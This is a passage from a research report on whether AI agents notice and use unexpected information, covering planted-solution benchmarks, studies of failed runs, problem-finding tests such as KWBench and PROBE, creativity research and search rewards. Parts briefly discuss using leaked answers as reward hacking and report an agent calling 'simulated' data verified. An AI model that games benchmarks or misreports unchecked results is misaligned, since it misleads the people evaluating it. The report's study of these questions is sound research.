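An agent has discovered the solution if the file name or command has appeared in its context. It has interacted with the solution if it has issued a command that refers to it, for example to read or run the file. If c of n attempts meet one of these standards, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is:

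1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If four of ten attempts involve an interaction, the figure is 40% for one attempt and 98% for five. The table gives the figures for one attempt.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: discovered, interacted | SWE-Bench Verified: discovered, interacted | AppWorld: discovered, interacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81%, 37% | 98%, 17% | 98%, 0.5% |
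| GLM-4.7 | 79%, 50% | 53%, 6% | 100%, 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, with extra training | 80%, 50% | 94%, 15% | 91%, 6% |

The solutions mostly did little to improve the agents' results. gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, from 44.5% to 55.9%, but by only 2.6 points on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified.

The two benchmarks that use a file define discovery loosely. An agent that lists its working folder counts as having discovered solution.sh, even though it hasn't touched the file under OverclaimBench's rule. Some of the gap on those benchmarks therefore comes from agents choosing poorly where to look. The AppWorld result is stronger evidence that agents ignore what they have seen, because the command's effect was written on the help page.

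### What made agents more or less curious

Engländer and colleagues found that an extra tool made agents less likely to investigate. They ran gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench Verified in the SWE-agent scaffold, with and without a special file-editing tool. The tool reduced interaction with the solution from 16% to 8%. They suggest that an agent with such a tool starts using it right away instead of first examining its surroundings.

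More reasoning increased interaction on two of the benchmarks. As gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort went from low to high, interaction rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 1% to 17% on SWE-Bench Verified, but stayed near zero on AppWorld.

Instructions to explore also helped. gpt-oss-120b interacted with the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of attempts with a plain prompt, 29% when told to explore first, and 37% when told to investigate every file it discovered. The headline figures for Terminal-Bench come from this last prompt, so in most attempts gpt-oss-120b also failed to follow an explicit instruction.

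Training on a narrow set of tasks reduced agents' curiosity. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On the original AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often in a single attempt (44% against 35%), but the broadly trained copy did slightly better with ten attempts (64% against 62%). With the solutions in place, the broadly trained copy used them at least once in ten attempts on 42% of tasks, compared with 27% for the other. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that explore without a task. Training on specific tasks reduced the share of important places and objects that Qwen3-4B found from 28.5% to 18.8%.

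Engländer and colleagues say that the configurations that maximise curiosity also achieve the best results on the original benchmarks. This holds for their Terminal-Bench prompts, where telling the agent to investigate every file raised ordinary success from 40.0% to 44.5%. But the editing tool halved interaction while raising SWE-agent's success on the original SWE-Bench Verified from 6% to 51%. A developer who cared only about the success rate would add the tool and might never notice that the agent had become less curious.

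### Whether ignoring a leaked answer is good conduct

An agent might leave solution.sh alone because using it would be cheating, just as a person who found the answers to an exam on their desk ought not to use them. Many AI developers and testers would approve. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, treats using leaked solutions as benchmark hacking. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts even reading a file of hidden grading data as an exploit. Opening a file that contains the answer can therefore count as curiosity in one test and misconduct in another.

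To answer this objection, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to review what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution they didn't use. The review found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. On every benchmark, the agent wrote that it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of cases. In the other cases, it usually either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it and moved on. More reasoning also made agents more likely to use the solution, whereas one would expect it to make a scrupulous agent more careful.

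The best evidence comes from a test that put the Terminal-Bench solution in a file named README.md. gpt-oss-120b interacted with that file 37.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as when it was named solution.sh. An agent has no moral reason to avoid a README file, and has no way to tell that it contains the answer without opening it.

But a model could have learned in training to ignore leaked answers without writing down a reason, and reading its reasoning would not reveal that. This is most plausible for AppWorld, where the description left no doubt about what the command did. When Engländer and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to look for solution.sh and execute it, interaction with the file rose to 95%. The model was therefore able to use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission to do so.

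A cleaner test would plant something unexpected that an honest agent clearly should use, such as a note saying that the customer has changed the requirements. The double charge is another good example, because reporting it wouldn't look like cheating.

### Whether newer models differ

Engländer and colleagues tested the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and several versions of Command A Reasoning. None is close to the current frontier, and the evidence on newer models is indirect.

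*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 found a publicly available fix and copied it. Because it had gone looking for the fix, the case is weak evidence of how it treats things it comes across by chance. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to find the item a user is referring to. Once the right item had turned up, the stronger agents chose it 87% to 91% of the time, and 70% to 92% of their failures occurred before it turned up. Agents seem to use things they were looking for much more reliably than things they come across by chance.

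*Infinity Machine* (2026) offers some encouraging anecdotes. Its research agents reported faults in the software their operator had given them, including a checking program that crashed because of unfilled placeholders. One agent noticed that two benchmark files were identical. A crash is hard to ignore, though, and the account doesn't include the number of faults the agents missed.

### Contrary evidence in failed runs

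Agents also ignore evidence that nobody planted. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs, mostly from systems in which several agents answer questions together. They traced each failure to its earliest cause, which typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven of those 68 runs. In 60 of them (88%), an agent could see the evidence but none acted on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of the 19, an agent checking the answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified.

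In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

A separate instance of Claude annotated each run. Wang and colleagues did not check its judgements against those of human annotators using the same protocol. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of these, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake. The two needn't match exactly, since an error can begin before the decisive mistake. Claude also read each run to the end before deciding what counted as contrary evidence, so it may have counted clues that were obvious only in hindsight.

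The study included only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Suppose agents make an error and then see contrary evidence in 100 runs. They act on it in 60 of those runs, and 55 of the 60 recover. Of the 45 runs that fail, agents acted on the evidence in only five, or 11%. That is about the same as the seven in 68 that Wang and colleagues found, even though the agents in this example acted on the evidence in 60% of all the runs.

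*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that agents in such systems may fail more often at finding the right evidence for a question than at using evidence they already have. It reports 715 runs in which agents didn't retrieve the evidence they needed or matched it to the wrong question, and 300 in which they had a relevant result but ignored it or didn't share it.

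### Whether agents are curious or only sampling

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents don't explore curiously at all. A language model uses the text in its context to assign probabilities to what comes next, and its weights don't change while it works. Developers can make its output more varied, have it try several lines of reasoning or give it more documents to read. Amayuelas and colleagues say that these methods change what the model receives or how its output is chosen, but don't improve its representation of its surroundings. They call the result stochastic exploration.

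Their idea of curiosity comes from research on machines that learn by trial and error. Early designs rewarded a machine whenever it observed something it hadn't predicted. Such a machine could spend forever watching random noise on a television, because it could never predict the noise. Later designs rewarded improvement in the machine's predictions, so it got no reward for watching things it couldn't learn to predict. An agent that investigated every oddity in the payments code would similarly waste time on harmless ones, such as the ten-minute timeout.

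From this tradition, Amayuelas and colleagues derive five conditions for a curious agent:

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
4. What it learns remains available after the observations have left its context window.
5. It decides for itself what is worth investigating.

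An agent that meets the first four criteria is curious about a subject someone gives it, and the fifth applies to open-ended work. For example, a stochastic agent studying a new material might think of many hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the most informative experiment, and use what it learned to choose the next.

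By this standard, a memory of past failures isn't enough, because an agent can consult it without choosing any action in order to learn from it. Amayuelas and colleagues do think the first four conditions are achievable. They cite WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings and seeks out observations that those hypotheses predict badly, all without changing the model's weights.

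The main objection is that a model can learn within its context. Its predictions often improve as it reads more, which some researchers describe as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning could satisfy the first two conditions. But they argue that it doesn't by itself satisfy the third, because the agent still chooses actions to complete its task, or the fourth, because the learning is lost when the context ends.

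The reply on the fourth condition matters less for a short search, because an agent that can keep everything it has read about a payments service in context doesn't need to remember it afterwards. If it runs out of context, it can write notes to a file.

On the third condition, the claim that agents don't explore curiously is stronger than the argument supports. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when the relevant computation may happen inside a model, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to choose the most informative query when it searched for the hidden threshold, but it may also have been following a familiar routine.

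Agents don't mainly fail by exploring too randomly. In HillSearch, the models failed by staying close to what they had found, and a program that spent most of its budget on scattered random points beat them all. Engländer and colleagues found that making gpt-oss-120b's output more or less random hardly changed how often it used the planted solution.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose behavioural tests that could help settle the question. For the third condition, a tester would offer the agent two actions about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. For the fourth, the tester would clear the agent's context and check whether its predictions stay accurate with its notes but not without them.

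*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) sorts the moves that people and models make in unfamiliar games into those that explore without a hypothesis, those that test one, and those that investigate an unexpected outcome. Sorting an agent's moves this way in the payments test would show how often it follows up a surprise when there is no leaked answer for it to avoid.

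## Whether finding problems is separate from solving them

Following up a surprise may or may not take the same skill as solving a problem that someone has described. Most benchmarks describe the problem, as *ContextBench* does with its issue reports. If agents that are good at solving problems are also good at finding them, scores on those benchmarks are a fair guide to how well an agent would audit code that nobody has complained about. Otherwise, an agent could lead the rankings and still miss the double charge.

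People who call finding and solving separate may be making any of three claims:

- **Separate scores:** a tester can measure how well an agent finds problems and how well it solves them, and report two numbers.
- **Separate variation:** some agents are better at finding and others at solving, so neither number predicts the other well.
- **Separate abilities:** finding and solving depend on different knowledge or processes, so improving one need not improve the other.

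Even if agents' scores for finding problems vary separately from their scores for solving them, this does not by itself show that finding and solving are separate abilities. Two agents might be equally able to notice a double charge but get different finding scores because only one is inclined to look for faults when asked for a release note.

### The art students

The best-known evidence comes from a study of art students by Getzels and the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, which Sawyer describes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Each of the 31 students chose some objects from a set of 27, arranged them on a table and had one hour to draw them. About half settled on an arrangement quickly and spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, changed materials and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Getzels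 and Csikszentmihalyi treated this exploration as problem finding, because these students were still working out what their drawing would be.

A panel of art critics judged the explorers' drawings to be more original and compelling. Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and recorded outcomes such as gallery shows, sales and whether they still made art. The explorers had been far more successful. Of the 11 students who had explored least, eight had left art altogether.

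*The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), a collection of earlier papers, reports that twenty years after the original tests, the students' recognition as artists was unrelated, or slightly negatively related, to their scores on IQ and problem-solving tests. Their tendency to explore and to formulate new problems still predicted success.

This pattern suggests that the ability to find problems varies separately from the ability to solve them, but the sample is very small. Eight out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 90%. If problem-solving scores had a true correlation of 0.3 with success, a study of 27 people would fail to detect it about two-thirds of the time.

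The study also observed how students worked, which may reflect interest as much as ability. Students who cared little about fine art might have rushed the exercise and later changed profession without being any worse at finding problems. Recognition depends on other things too, and Csikszentmihalyi notes that young artists have to promote themselves to gallery owners and collectors. The objects on the table had no fault to find, so the exercise is a poor model of an audit.

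### Correlations between tests

*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), so one score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Results differed widely between studies, partly because of the participants' ages and the subject matter of the problems.

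This correlation is little evidence of whether finding problems is separate from solving them, because a creativity score does not measure how well someone solves a stated problem. A weak link between finding and creativity is compatible with either a strong or a weak link between finding and solving.

Studies that compare finding and solving more directly have produced conflicting results. Abdulla writes that Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels (1971) found that people who formulated problems well also tended to solve them well, while Bouchard and Drauden (1976) found the opposite using a similar method. Arlin (1975) found a positive relationship and argued that people must reach a problem-solving stage before they can reach a problem-finding stage, which some solvers never reach. Other researchers repeated Arlin's study in 1977 and found no relationship.

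Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues list a study in which 80 people took three tests. One presented them with problems, another asked them to generate problems, and the third used problems they had discovered themselves. Scores for generating problems correlated with scores on the other two tests at between 0.31 and 0.51. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues also describe a different study, whose researchers called problem finding "by definition statistically independent" of problem solving, although scores on the researchers' own two tests correlated at 0.32.

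Such correlations depend heavily on the choice of tests. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues tested 90 pupils and found that the number of problems a pupil listed correlated at 0.70 with the number of uses the pupil listed for everyday objects, but at only 0.14 with the number of things the pupil saw in abstract shapes. Listing problems and listing uses may correlate partly because the two tasks are so similar.

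Unreliable tests also weaken a correlation. A test's reliability is roughly how well its scores would correlate with those from a repeat of the same test. If the true correlation between finding and solving is r, and the two tests have reliabilities a and b, the expected correlation between the scores is:

observed correlation = r√(ab)

If finding problems and solving them were the same ability, and the test of each had a reliability of 0.5, the scores would correlate at only 0.5. Both tests must therefore be reliable for a low correlation to be evidence that the two abilities vary separately.

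### Simon and Csikszentmihalyi

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, denied that finding problems needs a theory of its own. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argued that scientists formulate problems by heuristic search, using rules of thumb to explore possible problems. Chess players choose moves in the same way.

Simon gave an example from 1935, when he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget. He had learned in economics that the next dollar spent on maintaining playgrounds should bring the same return as the next dollar spent on staff, which is the same rule used in search theory to divide hours of searching. Nobody in the city seemed to decide that way. This surprised Simon and led him to a new problem, how people reason when they cannot calculate the best choice, which he was still working on 52 years later.

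Simon thought a program could experience this kind of surprise. He and Deepak Kulkarni had written KEKADA, which imitated the research strategy of the biochemist Hans Krebs. When a result contradicted the program's expectations, it looked for an explanation. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon had also called the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems vague, and he saw no reason to think AI would need new kinds of techniques for the ill-structured ones.

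Simon and Csikszentmihalyi debated the question in 1988 in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Much of the argument concerned BACON, a program by Simon and his colleagues that had rediscovered scientific laws from data. Csikszentmihalyi argued that BACON found regularities only because its programmers had chosen data they knew contained them and had given it the means to describe them. He said a reasonably bright high-school student could make the same discoveries with the same help, and nobody would call the student creative. In this report's terms, BACON worked in the posed condition.

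Simon explained Alexander Fleming's work partly by a rule of watching for the unexpected. Csikszentmihalyi asked why, in that case, Fleming had inspected his leftover Petri dishes when thousands of other researchers, presumably just as good at solving problems, had not.

Liu (1996) points out that Simon and his colleagues admitted in 1962 that their programs relied on people to supply significant problems. But they believed a program could choose smaller problems on the way to a goal, and they suggested that the real creativity might lie in choosing problems. Liu proposes treating creative work as one large ill-defined problem whose parts are finding the problem, a method and a solution.

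Simon and Csikszentmihalyi were partly answering different questions. Simon asked what processes discovery involves, while Csikszentmihalyi asked what distinguishes more creative researchers from less creative ones. Even if finding and solving problems are both heuristic search, a researcher could be much better at one than the other. Simon's view therefore counts against finding and solving being separate abilities, but it allows researchers' skill at each to vary separately.

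Csikszentmihalyi suggested that finding problems and solving them might require opposite, or at least unrelated, strategies, but conceded that hard evidence was "still rather scant". He relied on the familiar case of brilliant students who enter graduate school and never find an interesting thesis topic. This gives his idea some support, but such students might also fail because they lack interest, confidence or a good supervisor.

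### KWBench

A tester can run the same AI agent on the same task with and without stating the problem. KWBench, which Maloo published in April 2026, contains only tasks that don't state the problem. Each of its 223 tasks is a request for ordinary professional work, such as a plan or an assessment, with materials that contain signs of a problem the request doesn't mention. In one task, a company pays a reward for each bug found in its software, and the number of finds has risen by 316%. The data show that for 67% of the bugs, the finder had also written the code, which suggests that developers are creating bugs to collect the reward. Every model praised the scheme's success.

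Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, five of them mandatory. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise, if g is the share of the five "good-to-have" criteria that it meets and i is the share of the five "ideal" ones, its score is:

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks (27.9%). GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1%. On the tasks each model passed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.6% on average and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%. Maloo concludes that models differ in which problems they recognise, but hardly at all in how well they work after recognising one.

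Some of this similarity comes from the formula, which gives every passing answer at least 40%. Among the top 12 models, average scores on passed tasks ranged from 71.7% to 84.1%. Of the credit beyond the automatic 40%, the models earned between 53% and 74%, which is a wider range.

The answers that scored zero in Maloo are better evidence. Opus 4.6 still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on the tasks it failed, so it could do much of the expected work while missing something essential.

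A model can fail a task even after finding the problem, because the mandatory criteria also cover solutions. In one task, an investor who will profit if a company's share price falls has published an attack on the company. Rebutting the attack point by point is a trap, because the investor has prepared replies. To pass, an answer must avoid the trap, explain it, attack the investor's credibility, propose a financial move such as buying back shares, and suggest a way to gain time. A model that saw the trap but preferred another response would score zero, the same as a model that noticed nothing. Under Maloo's guidelines, at least 40% of criteria should test proposed solutions.

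The mix of tasks causes a similar difficulty. Only 85 of the 223 tasks are meant to test whether a model recognises hidden strategic behaviour. Another 105 test whether it can carry out work such as financial analysis or research planning.

Requiring an answer to meet all five mandatory criteria also makes a low pass rate likely. A model that met each criterion 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 28% of tasks. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of the criteria that an answer met, even a perfect answer would fail 23% of the time. The only judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the 16 models tested. Maloo reported each model's best of three runs. This probably raised the scores by no more than a few points, because a model's best and worst runs typically differed by one to three points.

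Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often passed different tasks. Both passed 26 tasks, Opus 4.6 alone passed another 35, and GPT-5.4 alone passed another 21. The two models may be good at recognising different problems, but Maloo accepts that random variation could also explain the difference. Comparing two runs of the same model would show how much of the difference is random.

Maloo also reports that the models explain the relevant concepts correctly when asked directly. But it's easier to explain what a conflict of interest is than to deal with one in a particular company. A better comparison would give the models the same tasks with the problem stated, which Maloo lists as future work along with testing human professionals. Without that comparison, a zero could mean either that the model missed the problem or that it couldn't have solved it anyway. The models Maloo tested are also now well behind the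 frontier, so the 27.9% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

### Separate scores for search, identification and action

Pasternak and colleagues' PROBE benchmark, from October 2025, scores the stages separately. It is unrelated to the code-auditing test of the same name, in which agents reported only a handful of problems. Each of its 1,000 samples contains about 79 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an imaginary employee. Some of these items reveal a problem, such as an overdue review. The model must list them, describe the problem, and choose the right action from about 25, filling in details such as whom to contact.

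The search score is F1, which combines the precision P and recall R of the model's list of documents:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A model gets full credit for identification if all the details are right and half credit if only the essential ones are. The action score gives a correct action full or half credit, depending on how many of the important details the model supplied.

| Model | Search (F1) | Identification | Action |
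|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

GPT-4.1-mini matched GPT-5 on identification despite a far lower search score. All the documents were already in the model's context, so the search score measures which ones it listed, not where it looked. The result could mean that searching and recognising are separate, or that GPT-4.1-mini used a document and then failed to list it.

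GPT-4.1-mini may also have guessed the problem. The models received a description of the employee's work and common difficulties, and Pasternak and colleagues had generated each problem from that description. They used GPT-4.1 to generate the data, which may have made the problems easier for a smaller model from the same family to guess. They acknowledge that some models reached a good identification score without good evidence, and call this being "right for the wrong reasons". A tester could check for guessing by removing the documents that reveal the problem. If GPT-4.1-mini's identification score stayed near 0.42, it had been guessing.

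DeepSeek-R1's results point to a flaw in the identification score. The model scored 0.04 for identification but 0.19 for action, almost as much as GPT-4.1-mini. A random choice among 25 actions would be right only 4% of the time, and the model also had to supply the details. DeepSeek-R1 must therefore often have understood the problem well enough to act on it. Pasternak and colleagues found that it described problems in general terms and lost credit for this.

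Two models can get the same identification score in different ways. One could score 0.42 by getting everything right 42% of the time, and another by getting only the essentials right 84% of the time. The second model would have less of the information it needed to act.

The search and action scores have a correlation of about 0.96 across the nine models in the main comparison. This is only weak evidence that the two skills don't vary separately, because the models range from small to frontier, and almost any two skills will correlate in such a mixed group. Comparing models of similar overall strength would be more informative.

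Pasternak and colleagues also gave three people 25 samples each in a much shorter form, with the irrelevant documents removed. Two of them identified problems about equally well (0.86 and 0.82) but scored 0.88 and 0.56 on action. With so few people and samples, this only hints that the two skills can vary separately.

The benchmark also shows that performance can depend heavily on search. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as GPT-5 when all the documents were in its context. When Pasternak and colleagues ran it in three agent scaffolds, where it had to retrieve documents with search tools, its identification scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. The scaffolds also changed the prompts and output format, so retrieval may not account for the whole drop. Still, it seems that a model can often recognise a problem in material it is given but almost never find the same problem when it has to search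 without knowing what it is looking for.

### Research problems and security flaws

Other benchmarks test almost nothing but solving. In *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), one model turned the abstracts of 1,214 research papers into problem statements that left out the solution. Another model then proposed a solution after reading only the statement. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-235B wrote statements of about equal quality. But on one set of statements, 74% of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions passed strict marking, compared with 44% of Qwen-235B's.

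These two models seem to differ more in solving problems than in stating them. But rewriting an abstract that already contains the problem is much easier than finding one. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge, and may have given higher scores to solutions like its own.

Security benchmarks such as BountyBench and EVMbench separately score how well an agent detects a flaw, exploits it and repairs it. Scores that rose at different rates from one model to the next would be better evidence of separate abilities than a low detection score beside a high repair score. An agent may do better at repair simply because it already knows about the flaw and has less left to do. There is some sign of different rates in Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear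 practical gain in finding them. The public evidence was not good enough to measure that gain, which may still have been large.

### An experiment with four conditions

None of these tests varies the location and the statement of the problem independently for the same defect. A tester could do so in the payments repository by adding one or two sentences to the request:

| | Problem not stated | Problem stated |
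|---|---|---|
| **Location not given** | "Prepare version 3.2 for release and fix anything that would harm customers." | Add: "Some customers may be charged twice." |
| **Location given** | Add: "Pay attention to the retry file and the bank client." | Add both sentences |

In every condition, the agent has the whole repository and the same budget, and is asked for repairs instead of a release note. Success can then be judged the same way throughout, by whether the script that imitates a slow bank records only one charge after the agent's changes. The problem statement describes what happens to customers but not the cause, because "check the retries" would also reveal the location.

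Naming a file may make an agent suspicious of it, so the tester also needs runs in which the request names two files that have no faults, and runs in which customers are not being charged twice. An agent that changes working code in those runs is reacting to the hint rather than to a fault.

Suppose an agent has these success rates:

| | Problem not stated | Problem stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Location not given** | 20% | 60% |
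| **Location given** | 45% | 80% |

With both hints, the agent still fails 20% of the time, so it sometimes cannot repair a fault it knows about. Its success rate falls by 20 percentage points without the location and by 35 without the problem statement. This agent would gain more from getting better at recognising faults than at choosing files.

The tester can justify separate scores for finding and solving if the differences between conditions are about the same when the experiment is repeated. Showing separate variation requires at least two agents. Suppose they perform as follows:

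| | Neither hint | Both hints |
|---|---|---|
| Better solver | 30% | 90% |
| Better finder | 50% | 70% |

The two agents' ranking reverses between the conditions, which could not happen if a single ability determined success in both and more of it always helped. It would be weaker evidence if one agent's score only dropped more than the other's. For example, a single ability could explain one agent falling from 95% to 60% and another from 85% to 30%, because scores near 100% have little room to differ.

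The tester needs about 93 independent runs per agent, by the formula used earlier, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 50%. The runs should also cover many kinds of defect, because otherwise one agent may find more defects only because it knows more about one kind, such as those involving retries.

An agent's success rate without hints, divided by its success rate with both hints, roughly estimates how often it finds a problem that it could repair. The estimate is 33% for the better solver and 71% for the better finder. It assumes that the problems an agent finds are no easier to repair than the ones it misses.

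To test whether finding and solving problems are separate abilities, testers have to change something about an agent and see which of its success rates changes. Suppose an agent solves 20% of problems without hints and 60% with both hints, so it finds a third of the problems it could repair. A manual on repairing payment software might raise these rates to 30% and 90%. The agent would then be better at solving problems but would still find only a third of those it could repair. A list of the files it hasn't opened might instead raise the rate without hints to 40% and leave the rate with both hints at 60%. The agent would then find two-thirds of the problems it could repair without being any better at repairing them. If testers found both patterns across many defects and agents, that would be good evidence that the abilities are separate.

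An agent might also be able to find problems but not be inclined to look for them. To check this, the tester can add a version of the request that reads only, "There may be a problem that nobody has mentioned." If this sentence closes most of the gap, the agent was mainly not inclined to look. Maloo suggests several reasons why models might not look, including training that rewards agreeable answers and a habit of completing the task exactly as stated.

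### Whether finding already takes a solver's knowledge

An agent has to know how retries go wrong to judge that a file called "retry" might hide a double charge, and it needs much the same knowledge to repair a faulty retry. Someone could therefore object that judging information scent is already part of solving the problem, and that the experiment divides a single skill at an arbitrary point. Root-Bernstein's observation that a well-defined problem is close to its solution supports this objection. So does Simon's story about Milwaukee, because he says the city's budgeting would have looked entirely natural to someone with no training in economics.

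Finding and solving problems rely on some of the same knowledge, as the objection says, so the two scores should correlate. But an agent can have that knowledge and not use it until someone asks. If an agent repairs the double charge when given both hints but misses it without them, it knew enough to solve the problem but didn't find it.

The agent might still have lacked the knowledge that would have led it to the right file. The tester can find out by asking it, without showing it the repository, which parts of a payments service most need checking before a release. If the agent mentions retries but never opens the retry file during the task, it knew where to look and didn't apply that knowledge. If it doesn't mention them, it may have missed the fault because it knew too little about payment systems. The objection would be much stronger if agents that answered this question equally well,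 and repaired faults equally well, also found faults equally often, because differences in knowledge would then explain the differences in finding faults.

Finding a problem can also take less knowledge than solving it. A customer who sees two charges on a bank statement has found a problem, even if they can't read the code. Arlin's view that people must be able to solve problems before they can find them is therefore too strong for problems with visible symptoms. The view is more plausible for an agent inspecting the service before release, when no slow bank response has yet caused a double charge.

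## Training agents to allocate search better

An agent may have learned that retries often go wrong and still not open the retry file. Reinforcement learning can change such habits. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. The simplest grader scores only the final answer. In the payments case, it would give 1 if the agent reported the double charge and 0 if it didn't.

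If the score depends only on the final answer, an agent that never opened the retry file would get the same zero as one that opened it and misread the loop. Training can't reinforce the good search and correct the bad reading from that score alone. An agent that guessed correctly about double charging without opening anything would get full marks.

Success is also rare at first, which makes learning slow. Suppose an agent reads the faulty lines in 10% of attempts and recognises the fault in half of those, so it succeeds 5% of the time. If the training software compares eight attempts at the same repository, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time, and their equal scores give no information about which search was better. If agents also received some credit for reading the faulty lines, at least one attempt would score above zero in 57% of these groups instead of 34%.

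### Credit for finding the evidence

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used this kind of credit to train InForage, a small language model that answers questions with a search tool. The model writes out some reasoning, issues a query, reads the results, and repeats this until it gives an answer. If T is the number of steps, including the answer, its reward is:

reward = β^max(0, T − 2) × (answer score + α × coverage)

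Coverage is the share of the needed documents that the searches had found by the end. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding evidence counts relative to answering correctly. The factor β, also between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole reward for each step beyond two, the minimum for one search and an answer. The table shows the rewards for four hypothetical attempts with α = 0.5 and β = 0.9.

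| Attempt | Steps | Reward for the answer alone | InForage's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all the documents and answers correctly | 6 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Finds all the documents but misreads them | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Searches in the wrong places and answers wrongly | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds none of the documents but guesses correctly | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The reward now separates bad reading from bad searching. But with these weights, a lucky guess earns slightly more than a correct answer backed by all the evidence. Setting β to 0.95 fixes this by making the step penalty milder, so the well-supported answer earns 1.22.

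Most collections of questions record only the answers, so Qian and Liu built one that also records the search. Annotators began with a factual claim, searched the web, and gathered linked claims until a question needed at least four of them. They made 500 examples by hand. GPT-4o then followed the same procedure to produce 20,000 examples, and Qian and Liu kept 500 of these for testing. All the web pages dated from the first three months of 2025, which made it less likely that the model could answer without searching. Each example lists the pages that support its answer, so software can calculate coverage.

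Across eight sets of questions, InForage gave exactly the right answer 41.0% of the time on average. The next best system, Search-R1, which also learned to search through reinforcement learning, scored 35.6%. A model that searched only once before answering scored 26.5%. About a third of InForage's lead over Search-R1 came from Qian and Liu's own test questions. On the five sets that InForage hadn't trained on, it averaged 40.2% and Search-R1 averaged 36.0%.

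Some of the gain came from the new training data, but removing the credit for evidence also lowered performance across the question sets. Removing the step penalty lowered it too, except on Qian and Liu's own questions, which needed longer searches. The right step penalty therefore depends on the task.

InForage's model has only 3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version did better on most of the datasets. The model is also given questions that specify what to look for. A trainer could adapt the reward to problems the prompt doesn't mention by planting defects, because the trainer then knows what evidence the agent needs. A repository without a defect contains no such evidence, so coverage is undefined there. But leaving those repositories out of training would teach the agent that there is always something to find.

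### Rewards for learning something new

When nobody can list the needed evidence, a trainer can reward the agent for learning. There are several ways to measure this:

- **Surprise** is how improbable the agent considered what it saw: −log₂ p, where p is the probability it had assigned.
- **Information gain** is how far the observation changed the agent's beliefs.
- **Learning progress** is how much the agent's prediction errors have fallen.

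Suppose the payments repository contains a faulty test that passes or fails at random, and the agent knows each result is equally likely. The agent doesn't know how the bank client handles a repeated payment reference, but considers two rules equally likely.

| Reward, in bits | Running the random test, every time | Reading the bank client, first time | Reading it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
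| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 | 0 |

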